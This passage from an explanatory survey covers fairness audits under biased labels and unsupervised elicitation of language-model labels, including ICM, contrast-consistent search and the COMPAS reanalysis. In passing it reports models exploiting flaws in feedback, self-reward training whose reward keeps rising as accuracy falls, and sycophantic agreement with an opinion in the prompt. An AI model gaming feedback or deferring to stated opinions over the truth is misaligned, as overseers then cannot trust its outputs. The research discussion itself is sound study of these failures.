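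Language models that act as judges often make the same errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is worth only about two independent votes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes shared errors to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. Officials who learned from the same manual may also share errors.

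Some newer methods model the dependence between judges. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors that affect all the judges, such as a preference for long or formal answers. *JABER* (2026) assigns probabilities to two explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates them as new judgments arrive. These methods can help when a shared bias produces a different pattern of judgments than the truth would. In the stereotype example the patterns are the same, so the methods would need other evidence to distinguish bias from truth.

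### Inferring a hidden fair label

Many datasets have only one recorded label per person, so there is no agreement to measure. Anchlia and Choi (2023), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, make up for this with an assumption about the groups. They use a model from Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, which treats the recorded label as a distorted copy of a hidden fair label:

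P(x, g, Y, Y*) = P(x | g, Y*) × P(Y | g, Y*) × P(g) × P(Y*)

Here g is the person's group and Y* is the hidden fair label. The last factor doesn't depend on g, so the model assumes every group has the same share of positive fair labels. The second factor doesn't depend on x, so within a group the chance that the recorded label is wrong can depend on the fair label but not on the person's other features. Choi and colleagues show that without this second assumption, many hidden labels would fit the data equally well, including some unrelated to any of the features. They also start training with the hidden labels equal to the recorded ones, because swapping every hidden "yes" and "no" would not change the fit.

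The fitted model gives each person a probability w = P(Y* = 1 | x, g, Y). An auditor can then count a person with w = 0.5 as half a real case. The expected true positive rate of a group with n members is

(sum of w over flagged members) / (n × P(Y* = 1))

In Anchlia and Choi's example, two groups have 100 members each, and a classifier flags everyone with a certain feature. In one group, it flags 35 people whose recorded label is positive, each with a w of 0.86, and 35 whose recorded label is negative, each with a w of 0. Their w values add up to about 30. The fair label is positive for 40 of the group's members, so the expected true positive rate is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. The other group's rate is also 75 percent, but an audit using the recorded labels would give rates of 64 and 50 percent, falsely suggesting a gap between the groups.

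The paper says this classifier satisfies equalized odds, but its false positive rates for the two groups are 67 and 17 percent, so it satisfies only equal opportunity. The example also breaks the model's second assumption. In the first group, 12.5 percent of non-cases with the feature have a positive record, compared with 50 percent of non-cases without it. An auditor could not obtain the example's values of w by fitting this model.

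The method did well on simulated data, where Anchlia and Choi knew the true labels. Half the people in each group were real cases. In the minority group, 80 percent of real cases and 10 percent of non-cases were recorded as positive. In the majority group, the figures were 90 and 40 percent. With these error rates, 78 percent of the recorded labels were correct, compared with 90 to 94 percent of the inferred labels, depending on the number of features.

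The table shows the gap between the two groups' true positive rates, in percentage points, for four classifiers in the simulation with ten features. The last column uses labels drawn at random according to w.

| How the classifier was trained | Gap by true labels | Gap by recorded labels | Gap by inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| On true labels | 19.7 | 4.1 | 17.4 |
| On recorded labels | 49.4 | 44.5 | 49.0 |
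| On recorded labels, with a fairness constraint | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| On reweighted recorded labels | 5.2 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

The recorded labels understated the gap every time, and the inferred labels came closer to the true gap. A classifier trained on the inferred labels was 72 percent accurate, about the same as one trained on the true labels, while one trained on the recorded labels was 61 percent accurate. But the simulation followed the model's assumptions, so it doesn't show what happens when they are false.

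The evidence from real data is weaker. Anchlia and Choi used COMPAS, a dataset about repeat offending, and Adult, a dataset about income. The inferred labels matched the recorded ones for 98 percent of people in COMPAS and 97 percent in Adult, which they take as a reason to trust the inferred labels. But the true labels are unknown, and if the recorded labels were badly biased, a good correction would have to change many of them.

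For one classifier on Adult, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 25 points with the recorded labels, 39 with the randomly drawn inferred labels and 46 with the formula above. The last two are meant to estimate the same quantity. One possible reason they differ is that the formula gives both sexes the same share of positive labels, while the drawn labels may not.

For Adult, whether it makes sense to assume equal rates depends on what the hidden label Y* means. The assumption makes sense if Y* is what people would earn in a world without discrimination, but not if it is what they actually earn, because men and women could earn different amounts even if every recorded income were correct. If accurate records show real rates of 30 and 20 percent in two groups, the model has to give both groups the same rate and attribute the difference to biased recording.

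### What the records cannot settle

The recorded fraud rates of 10 percent in the northern district and 6 percent in the southern one fit at least three accounts.

| Assumption | True rate, north | True rate, south |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators find half of the fraud in both districts | 20% | 12% |
| They find half in the north and a quarter in the south | 20% | 24% |
| They find half in the north, and the true rates are equal | 20% | 20% |

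Each account reproduces the records exactly, so more records of the same kind would not help anyone choose between them. Nor would more records establish whether the errors are independent, since three honest officials and three who share a stereotype can leave identical files. Checks of fit can sometimes prove an assumption wrong, but a model that passes them may still have the wrong hidden variable.

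The choice therefore has to be based on knowledge of how the records were produced. If the southern office has half as many investigators per application, it probably doesn't find the same share of fraud as the northern one. An auditor who can't defend any one assumption can still calculate bounds that hold whatever the pattern of errors. Carefully investigating 500 randomly chosen southern applications would be more informative, because the three accounts predict that about 60, 120 and 100 of them are fraudulent.

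## Can a language model label its own training data better than people can?

Carefully investigating 500 welfare applications only helps if the investigators can recognise fraud, and on some tasks people judge badly even when they try. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. They were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even if their errors were random, a model trained on their labels would need about 25 times as many examples as one trained on correct labels. If the errors came from a shared stereotype about how men write, more labels would not correct them.

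Companies that train language models have the same problem. They pay people to write example answers or pick the better of two, and those people become less reliable as the tasks get harder. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that models copy mistakes in the examples and learn to exploit flaws in the feedback.

They propose leaving out the human labels. A pretrained language model, trained only to predict text, has processed many correct and faulty calculations, and its internal activity may already differ between the two. Getting a model to apply a distinction it has already learned is called elicitation. In unsupervised elicitation, the developer supplies the inputs and a short description of the task, the model produces the labels, and the developer trains the model on them.

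### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and records the network's activations (its internal numbers) for both. It then looks for a weighted sum of the activations that gives each statement a probability of being true. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for the "yes" and "no" statements, training minimises the average of

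(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Neither term uses labels, so the method doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", just as clustering produces groups without names.

Properties other than truth can also satisfy the formula that contrast-consistent search uses. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on prompts that included a character's opinion. Whether a statement agrees with the character also reverses when "yes" becomes "no", and the method sometimes detected this agreement instead of truth.

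### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues add a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. For labels y₁ to y_n on examples x₁ to x_n, it calculates

mutual predictability = Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples)

To get one term of the sum, the program writes the other examples and their labels into a prompt, adds example i, and reads the probability the model gives to the label y_i. The sum is high when all the labels follow a single rule the model can infer from the examples.

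Calling everything true is also a single rule. ICM therefore counts contradictions, such as "true" labels on two different answers to the same sum, or one label that rates response A above B and another that rates B above A. The complete score is

U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

where α is usually 50. The table applies this to four claims: 5 + 7 = 12, 5 + 7 = 13, 6 + 8 = 14 and 6 + 8 = 15. The probabilities are invented, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

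| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other three | α × mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, false, true, false | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, false, true | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The correct labels easily beat the mixed-up ones but lose to "true" everywhere, because the penalty for contradictions is small next to the first term. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly:

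1. Label eight examples at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably one whose label would constrain, or be constrained by, labels already in the set. The search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
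5. Accept the change if the score rises. If it falls by d, accept the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. Return to step 2.

The search sometimes accepts a worse score so that it can recover from a poor early choice. It has a 61 percent chance of accepting a drop of 5 at the first step and about a 2 percent chance at the thousandth. When the researchers made all eight starting labels wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately, because later steps corrected them.

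### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three sets of yes-or-no questions. For TruthfulQA, the model judges whether an answer that touches on a common misconception is correct. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, it judges whether a worked solution is right. For Alpaca, it judges which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless. The table gives test accuracy for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models after fine-tuning on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples, except for contrast-consistent search, which involves no fine-tuning.

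| | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Labels from one person per example | – | – | 65.5% |
| Labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| ICM labels | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |

ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels on the first two tasks and beat training on human labels on the third, Alpaca. The "correct" test answers for Alpaca are majority votes among four people, so ICM predicted a group's opinion better than training on one person's opinions did. This is useful for removing scattered human errors, but it isn't evidence that ICM's labels would be better where all four people share a mistake.

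The blog posts are a stronger test because the bloggers reported their own gender, so the correct answers don't depend on anyone's judgment. ICM reached about 80 percent accuracy, the same as prompting the model with correct labels and far above the human judges' 60 percent.

Accuracy alone doesn't explain why ICM labels work. Wen and colleagues randomly changed some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as ICM's, and the model did substantially worse with these in the prompt than with ICM's labels. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's existing concept better. But coherent labels built around the wrong concept might be just as easy to learn.

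In the largest experiment, the researchers trained a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM as described above needs every labelled example to fit in one prompt, so they used a variant that divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and relabels the part left out. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses this way, trained a reward model on them to score answers, and then trained the assistant to earn high scores. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

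The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants, so the result depends on how accurate that model's scores are.

Whether human labels produced a better reward model than ICM depended on the number of labels and the language model used. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained using ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 percent, but one trained on 5,000 human labels beat ICM on average. On two hard test sets where most of the reward models barely beat guessing, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66 percent of the time. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly ahead even of 5,000 human labels. In the first version of the work, which Anthropic summarised in June 2025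 and which used only Haiku, both the reward model and the assistant beat their human-supervised counterparts. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised labels to win once models are broadly better than people at the tasks being labelled.

### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and always labelled that poem the better one. They asked the model to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the word "sun" has no bearing on how the model judges poems.

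Adding "I like poems about the sun" to the instruction would presumably have fixed this. The problem is harder to fix when nobody has written the standard down, or when people apply it without being able to state it. Amsterdam's label "investigation worthy" may be such a case. A model could produce coherent labels for that phrase, but they would follow how its training text uses the phrase, which may differ from what the city's rules require. Like clustering, the model would also miss fraud that leaves no trace in the forms.

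### Simple methods close most of the gap

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, asked which parts of ICM produce its results. They used the same datasets to test several methods that need less compute than ICM and don't search for mutually predictable labels.

The method that takes the least effort is to show the model a few examples with random labels. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy within one point of that reached with correctly labelled examples. Four raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, compared with no examples. Wrong labels can help because any example shows the model what kind of question to answer and in what format. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61 percent, while correct labels in the prompt reached about 68 percent.

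Bootstrapping closed much of the remaining gap. The model labels some examples without help, then those labels go into the prompt for the next round, and this repeats for about two rounds. Another method collects the model's unaided answers, removes contradictions and trains the model on the result. This second method alone nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

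Part of ICM's lead over an unaided model also came from a formatting mistake. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a space, which tends to make Llama models predict a number instead of a word. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75 percent accuracy for the unaided model, compared with about 65 percent in the original paper, and they think prompt format may explain part of the difference. With correct labels, they measured about 78 percent. If their figures are right, the model needed very little elicitation to beat the human judges.

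TruthfulQA had a different flaw. The program that checked for contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and several of the candidate answers are wrong. The program required the model to label those answers all true or all false. Once the model labeled one false, it had the right label for the others, including any it would have got wrong on their own. Some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA may come from the correct labels, which it was supposed to do without.

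Correct labels regained their advantage when there were more of them. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used, and training on all of them raised accuracy by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size, so they could not say whether it would also fall behind. For each new label ICM adds, the model must reprocess the labels already in the set, so the computation grows with the square of the number of labels. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

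They also tried to reproduce ICM with the original code and settings, which Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65 percent, then gradually fell to 60 percent. Stopping the search at the peak would have produced good labels, but researchers would need correct labels to know when accuracy had peaked.

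Wen and colleagues had been suspicious of their own results, so they had deleted the correct labels from the data file and run the method again. One co-author had also obtained the findings independently with different code and another model. So ICM can work, but Shrivastava and colleagues heard from other researchers who had also failed to reproduce it.

### Why a model's own answers can lead it astray

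A related technique rewards a model for giving whichever answer is most common among its own attempts. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does. If p is the probability of the majority answer, training to the optimum for that reward changes it to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.80, and a second round makes it 0.92. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so a majority for a wrong answer grows just as fast.

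Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction. When the researchers trained a small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, it at first did as well as one trained on correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Better settings delayed the decline, but only until about 1,000 training steps at most. In another experiment, the researchers trained separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. The training changed whether the model's answer was correct for only three of them.

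*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why training on many problems at once adds a further risk. Every problem reinforces a parameter that pushes all answers the same way, for example towards a particular value or format, so that parameter can grow much faster than one that affects a single problem. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, a drift towards one answer would end at 50 percent accuracy. This fits the collapses Shrivastava and colleagues saw on large training sets, although they trained their models differently and the collapses may have had another cause.

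### Moral judgments and group opinions

Other groups have since had good results with ICM. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applied it to everyday moral questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. With each of four models, ICM's labels matched the crowdsourced answers at least 81 percent of the time on a sample of 2,024 questions. ICM helped much less with comparing the consequences of two actions, where the smaller Llama model's score rose only from 52 to 60 percent.

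The same study measured social bias with 8,094 statements that a particular group, such as women or poor people, has or should have a human right. ICM failed to affirm the right 4.1 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for pretrained models and 10 percent for chat models. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears, because a method that labelled every statement "true" would have made no errors, and mutual predictability favours uniform labels when they create no contradictions.

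*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict how people in 13 countries answer survey questions. The largest Llama model gave the most common national answer 71.7 percent of the time with ICM labels in the prompt, and 71.2 percent of the time with labels from the surveys. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had scattered errors did about eight points worse, which supports Wen and colleagues' finding that coherence matters apart from accuracy.

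The average combines very different results across countries. ICM clearly helped with Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results to poor representation of some populations in the model's training text. If so, a public agency using the method would get its least reliable labels for the groups that appear least in the text, and officials may already misjudge some of those groups.

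### Features more prominent than the truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard test datasets make elicitation easier than it is likely to be in practice. In those datasets, truth is the most prominent difference between examples, true and false cases are about equally common, and every question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time and tested methods including bootstrapping and contrast-consistent search, but not ICM.

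The first test added a distraction to GSM8K. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution after reading a professor's answer, which matched one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Models tend to agree with opinions in the prompt, which is called sycophancy, so the professor's view was easier to detect than whether the arithmetic was correct. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

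Clearly stating the right property in the prompt often didn't help. In a collection of political statements, nearly every method separated left-wing from right-wing statements even when the prompt asked which were factually correct. The exceptions combined many candidate directions in the model's activations.

Welfare applications could contain a similar distraction. Suppose a model labels applications as honest or fraudulent, and the most prominent difference between them is whether the applicant writes fluent Dutch. Labels based on fluency would be easy to predict from one another and would not contradict each other, so they could score very well under ICM while having nothing to do with fraud.

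Unbalanced data had a less consistent effect. Contrast-consistent search first subtracts the average activations of all "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activations, and does the same for "no" statements. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "yes" is false and every "no" is true, so the subtraction should remove the signal the method needs. Yet the method did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were. When all of them were right, it did significantly worse, as expected. A user who doesn't know the balance of the data wouldn't know which result to expect.

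For questions without an answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic with political value judgments. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and value judgments in between. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the arithmetic scores / variance of all scores

with equal weight on the two kinds of question. It approaches 1 if the value judgments all score near the middle and equals 0.5 if the two sets of scores look alike. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 0.6, including some that ranked the arithmetic well. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, as Canavan and colleagues report in a summary of the work.

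They also tried adding training on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and combining the scores of many candidate directions. Each remedy helped in some tests, but neither was reliable.

### Silent failure

Researchers found all these failures by comparing the model's labels with correct ones. Someone who turns to unsupervised elicitation because no trustworthy labels exist can't make that comparison. Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate method could then go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. The method's own measure of success can't replace the comparison, because in experiments by He and colleagues the reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

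A few human labels may expose some of these errors. For the three countries with the worst results, Mahbub and colleagues used survey answers in place of ICM's labels on the questions where it was least certain. Four such labels raised accuracy for Nigeria by 33 points, to 70 percent, while four labels on random questions gave 42 percent. The size of the gain is hard to trust, because each of the four runs used a single human label and all started from the same random seed. The approach also relies on the model being uncertain where it is wrong, so it would miss the errors of a model that confidently sorts by the wrong feature.

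The most striking results so far come from combining unsupervised methods with unreliable labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model's unreliable labels to train a larger one. They measured how much of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels each method closed. The best of four existing methods, which included unsupervised elicitation, closed 23 percent after a week of tuning by hand. AI agents that designed and ran their own experiments found a method that closed 97 percent. Another of their methods closed 93 percent by using contrast-consistent search to guess which answers were true, then giving more weight to examples where the guess matched the small model's label.

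The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored them against those labels. An agency with no trusted outcomes could not run that search. It could only use a method developed elsewhere, and such methods don't always transfer. One method had closed 78 percent of the gap, but when the researchers applied it to Anthropic's production data, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the margin of error.

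## What do wrong labels do to a fairness audit?

An agency that has no trustworthy labels for training a model usually has none for auditing it either. The auditor has to compare the model's flags with the outcomes that officials recorded. Depending on which cases the officials missed, the auditor may find a gap between groups that doesn't exist or overlook one that does.

### The same model under different records

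Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 300 people in each group are real cases. In both groups the model flags 200 of the real cases and 70 other people. Officials never record a case that isn't real. They have recorded all 300 cases in group A but only 180 in group B.

The auditor's findings for group B depend on which 180 cases are in the records. If officials detect flagged and unflagged cases equally often, the records contain 120 of the 200 flagged cases and 60 of the 100 unflagged ones. If officials investigate people the model flagged more closely, the records might contain 160 flagged cases and 20 unflagged ones.

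| Measure | Truth in both groups | Group B, recording unrelated to flags | Group B, flagged people investigated more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| True positive rate | 66.7% | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 74.1% | 44.4% | 59.3% |

When recording is unrelated to flags, 80 real cases that the model correctly flagged look like false alarms. The auditor would conclude that the model wrongly flags people in group B nearly twice as often as in group A, and that most flags in group B are mistakes. When officials investigate flagged people more, the model appears to be 22 points better at finding cases in group B. None of these differences is real. The selection rate stays the same because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

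The true positive rate is correct in the middle column because the recorded cases are a random sample of the real ones, as the simplest form of positive-unlabelled learning assumes. The sample is unlikely to be random once an agency uses its model to decide whom to investigate. If officials investigated only the people the model flagged, every recorded case would come from that group, and the true positive rate would appear to be 100 percent however many cases the model had missed.

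### How an unfair model can pass

Suppose a second model reproduces the records exactly, flagging the 300 recorded cases in group A and the 180 in group B. Measured against the records, it has a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it flags every real case in group A and only 60 percent of those in group B. If a flag leads to extra medical care, 120 people in group B who need that care will not get it.

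*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes how a careful employer could miss bias in its hiring model. The company trains the model to predict job applicants' future performance reviews, then checks its fairness on reviews held out of the training data. If managers rate some groups unfairly low, both sets of reviews contain the same bias, so the model can pass the check by reproducing it.

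Experiments on biased training data usually keep the test labels clean, so that errors in the test labels don't hide the damage. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. The model's true positive rate for that group fell, and fairness suffered considerably more than when members of the group were removed from the training data. An agency whose test labels had the same errors would see less of the damage, as in Anchlia and Choi's simulation.

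Missing outcomes can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose 100 loan applicants in each of two groups would repay. Loan officers approved 80 of them in group A and 40 in group B, so the bank knows the outcomes only for those people. In both groups, a new model approves 90 percent of the applicants who would repay and were approved by the officers, and 20 percent of those who would repay but were rejected. The model's true positive rate is 90 percent in both groups when measured on people with known outcomes, but 76 percent in group A and 48 percent in group B when measured on everyone who would repay.

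*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that minimising the gap among accepted people can produce a policy that hides the true gap. An auditor can instead predict the missing outcomes and include everyone, but errors in those predictions can distort the measured gap.

### Audits with two sets of labels

Medical imaging allows a direct test of these effects because some datasets have both expert labels and cheaper machine-made ones. The task is segmentation, in which a program outlines a structure such as a tumour. Researchers often score an outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1.

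In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used breast scans that each had an expert outline and a machine-made one. They trained a model on equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older patients. The model's average score was 0.040 lower for young patients than for older ones when measured against the expert outlines. The gap was 0.056, or 40 percent larger, when measured against the machine-made outlines, which were less accurate for young patients.

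The researchers then trained a second model on the machine-made outlines. Its true gap, measured against the experts' outlines, was 0.066, 66 percent larger than the first model's. The flawed labels therefore made the first model look less fair than it was, and training on them made the second model less fair.

When label errors are more severe, the measured gap can move in the opposite direction from the true one. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) took face photographs with correct outlines and shrank the outlines for some of the women. They measured overlap as the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the gap in this score between men and women, in percentage points.

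| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap by recorded outlines | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |

An auditor with only the recorded outlines would think that fairness had improved slightly, while the true gap had tripled. A likely reason is that when half the labels were wrong, the model still drew many women's outlines correctly and was scored lower for it. When three-quarters were wrong, it had learned to draw the smaller outlines, so it matched the faulty labels more often. Enlarging half of the women's outlines, rather than shrinking them, made a true gap of 1.65 points look like 8.28.

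Labels can also make a negligible difference statistically significant. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) audited a program that outlines bones and discs in neck scans. They compared its outlines of 76 scans first with expert outlines and then with those of another model trained on some of the same expert labels. The program's average score was 0.897 against the expert outlines and 0.973 against the other model's, because the two models tended to make the same mistakes. None of 63 tests for differences by sex, race or age was significant when the expert outlines were the reference, but 11 were significant with the other model's outlines, all of them for age.

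The age gap itself had shrunk from 2.7 to 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Juni and colleagues attribute the result to a drop in the spread of scores within each age group, to about a quarter of its former size. That can't fully explain it, because their test compares only the order of the scores, and squeezing all the scores closer together doesn't change their order. The machine-made reference must also have changed the order, perhaps by removing variation in how experts draw outlines.

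The reversal is also smaller than the count of tests suggests. By the usual approximation, a difference between the three age groups as large as the one measured against the expert outlines would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. The difference stopped being statistically significant only after the researchers corrected for running many tests. Measured against either reference, the program did slightly worse on patients aged 60 or over, whose spines are harder to outline. Juni and colleagues recommend that auditors report the size of a gap as well as its significance, and state who or what produced the reference labels.

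### How far recorded error rates can be from the true ones

Most auditors don't have a second set of labels, but they can still calculate which true error rates are compatible with the records. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict whether someone will reoffend, where the records show only whether police arrested the person again.

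Their main analysis assumes one-sided error: some people reoffend without an arrest, but nobody is arrested for an offence they didn't commit. Let α be the share of a group's members who are hidden cases, meaning real cases that the records miss. In a group of n people there are h = α × n of them. Let f be the number of hidden cases that the model flagged. With TP, FP, FN and TN counted from the recorded labels, the true rates are

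true positive rate = (TP + f) / (TP + FN + h)

false positive rate = (FP − f) / (FP + TN − h)

positive predictive value = (TP + f) / (TP + FP)

Correcting the labels moves each flagged hidden case from the false positives to the true positives, and each unflagged one from the true negatives to the false negatives. If the auditor knows the number of hidden cases, h, but not how many of them were flagged, f, setting f to zero and then to h gives the two extreme values of each rate, provided the records contain at least h false positives and at least h true negatives.

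In group B of the example, with recording unrelated to flags, there are 120 hidden cases, so α is 0.12.

| Measure | From the records | If the model flagged no hidden cases | If it flagged all of them | Truth (80 flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 66.7% | 40.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 18.3% | 21.4% | 4.3% | 10.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 44.4% | 44.4% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

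Even an auditor who knew that the records missed exactly 120 cases couldn't tell which group the model served better. But the three rates depend on each other. If the true positive rate is at its highest, the false positive rate must be at its lowest, so an auditor shouldn't combine the worst value of one rate with the best value of another.

### The COMPAS reanalysis

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and more often gave low-risk ratings to white defendants who went on to reoffend. Critics replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had about the same rate of re-arrest. Later papers proved that when recorded rates differ between groups, an imperfect score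 generally can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups.

Fogliato and colleagues tested a conclusion many people had drawn, that the unequal error rates merely reflected different rates of reoffending and would disappear if those rates were equal. They assumed that 12 percent of white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, which raises the white reoffending rate to the recorded Black rate. For simplicity, they treated the records on Black defendants as complete, so α represents the additional hidden offending among white defendants.

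Some evidence on drug crime supports the assumption that more offending is hidden among white people. Surveys cited in the paper suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing matter much less.

With α at 0.12, no way of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores made both the false positive rates and the true positive rates equal across the groups. Most divisions made the gaps between the groups larger than the recorded ones.

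Two recorded figures explain why. COMPAS rated as high risk 23 percent of the white defendants with no new arrest and 52 percent of those with one. Correcting the records moves the hidden reoffenders from the first set of people to the second:

- If the score rated more than 23 percent of them as high risk, their removal lowers the white false positive rate. That rate was already the lower one, so the gap grows.
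- If it rated fewer than 52 percent of them as high risk, their addition lowers the white true positive rate. That rate was also the lower one, so this gap grows too.

At least one of these conditions always holds, whatever the value of α, because both gaps could shrink only if hidden reoffenders were rated high risk less than 23 percent of the time and also more than 52 percent of the time, which is impossible. If the rate is between 23 and 52 percent, both gaps grow. That range seems plausible, since people who reoffend without being arrested may well have scores between those of recorded reoffenders and everyone else.

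A small amount of label error could overturn the finding that COMPAS was calibrated. In one test, calibration failed for some arrangements of hidden reoffenders at an α of 0.04, and for every arrangement at 0.07. Another test compared re-arrest rates at each of the ten score levels. COMPAS failed that test when Fogliato and colleagues added 20 hidden white reoffenders, all at level 8, which they chose because it had the largest effect. When they limited how many reoffenders could be hidden at any one level, COMPAS failed with 30.

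Wrong labels made it almost impossible to judge how well the score ranked people. Its recorded AUROC was about 0.69 for both races, but the true AUROC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 at α = 0.05, and from 0.51 to 0.84 at α = 0.12.

Wrong labels can also make a score look biased when it is not. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data. It overestimated white offenders' risk of re-arrest, so it looked biased against them. But the score would pass the calibration test if police had missed as few as 1,001 white reoffenders in addition to the 13,552 recorded. That is 6.9 percent of white reoffenders, beyond any share missed among Black ones. If police did miss that many, an agency that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias would create a real bias against Black offenders.

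### What the bounds can settle

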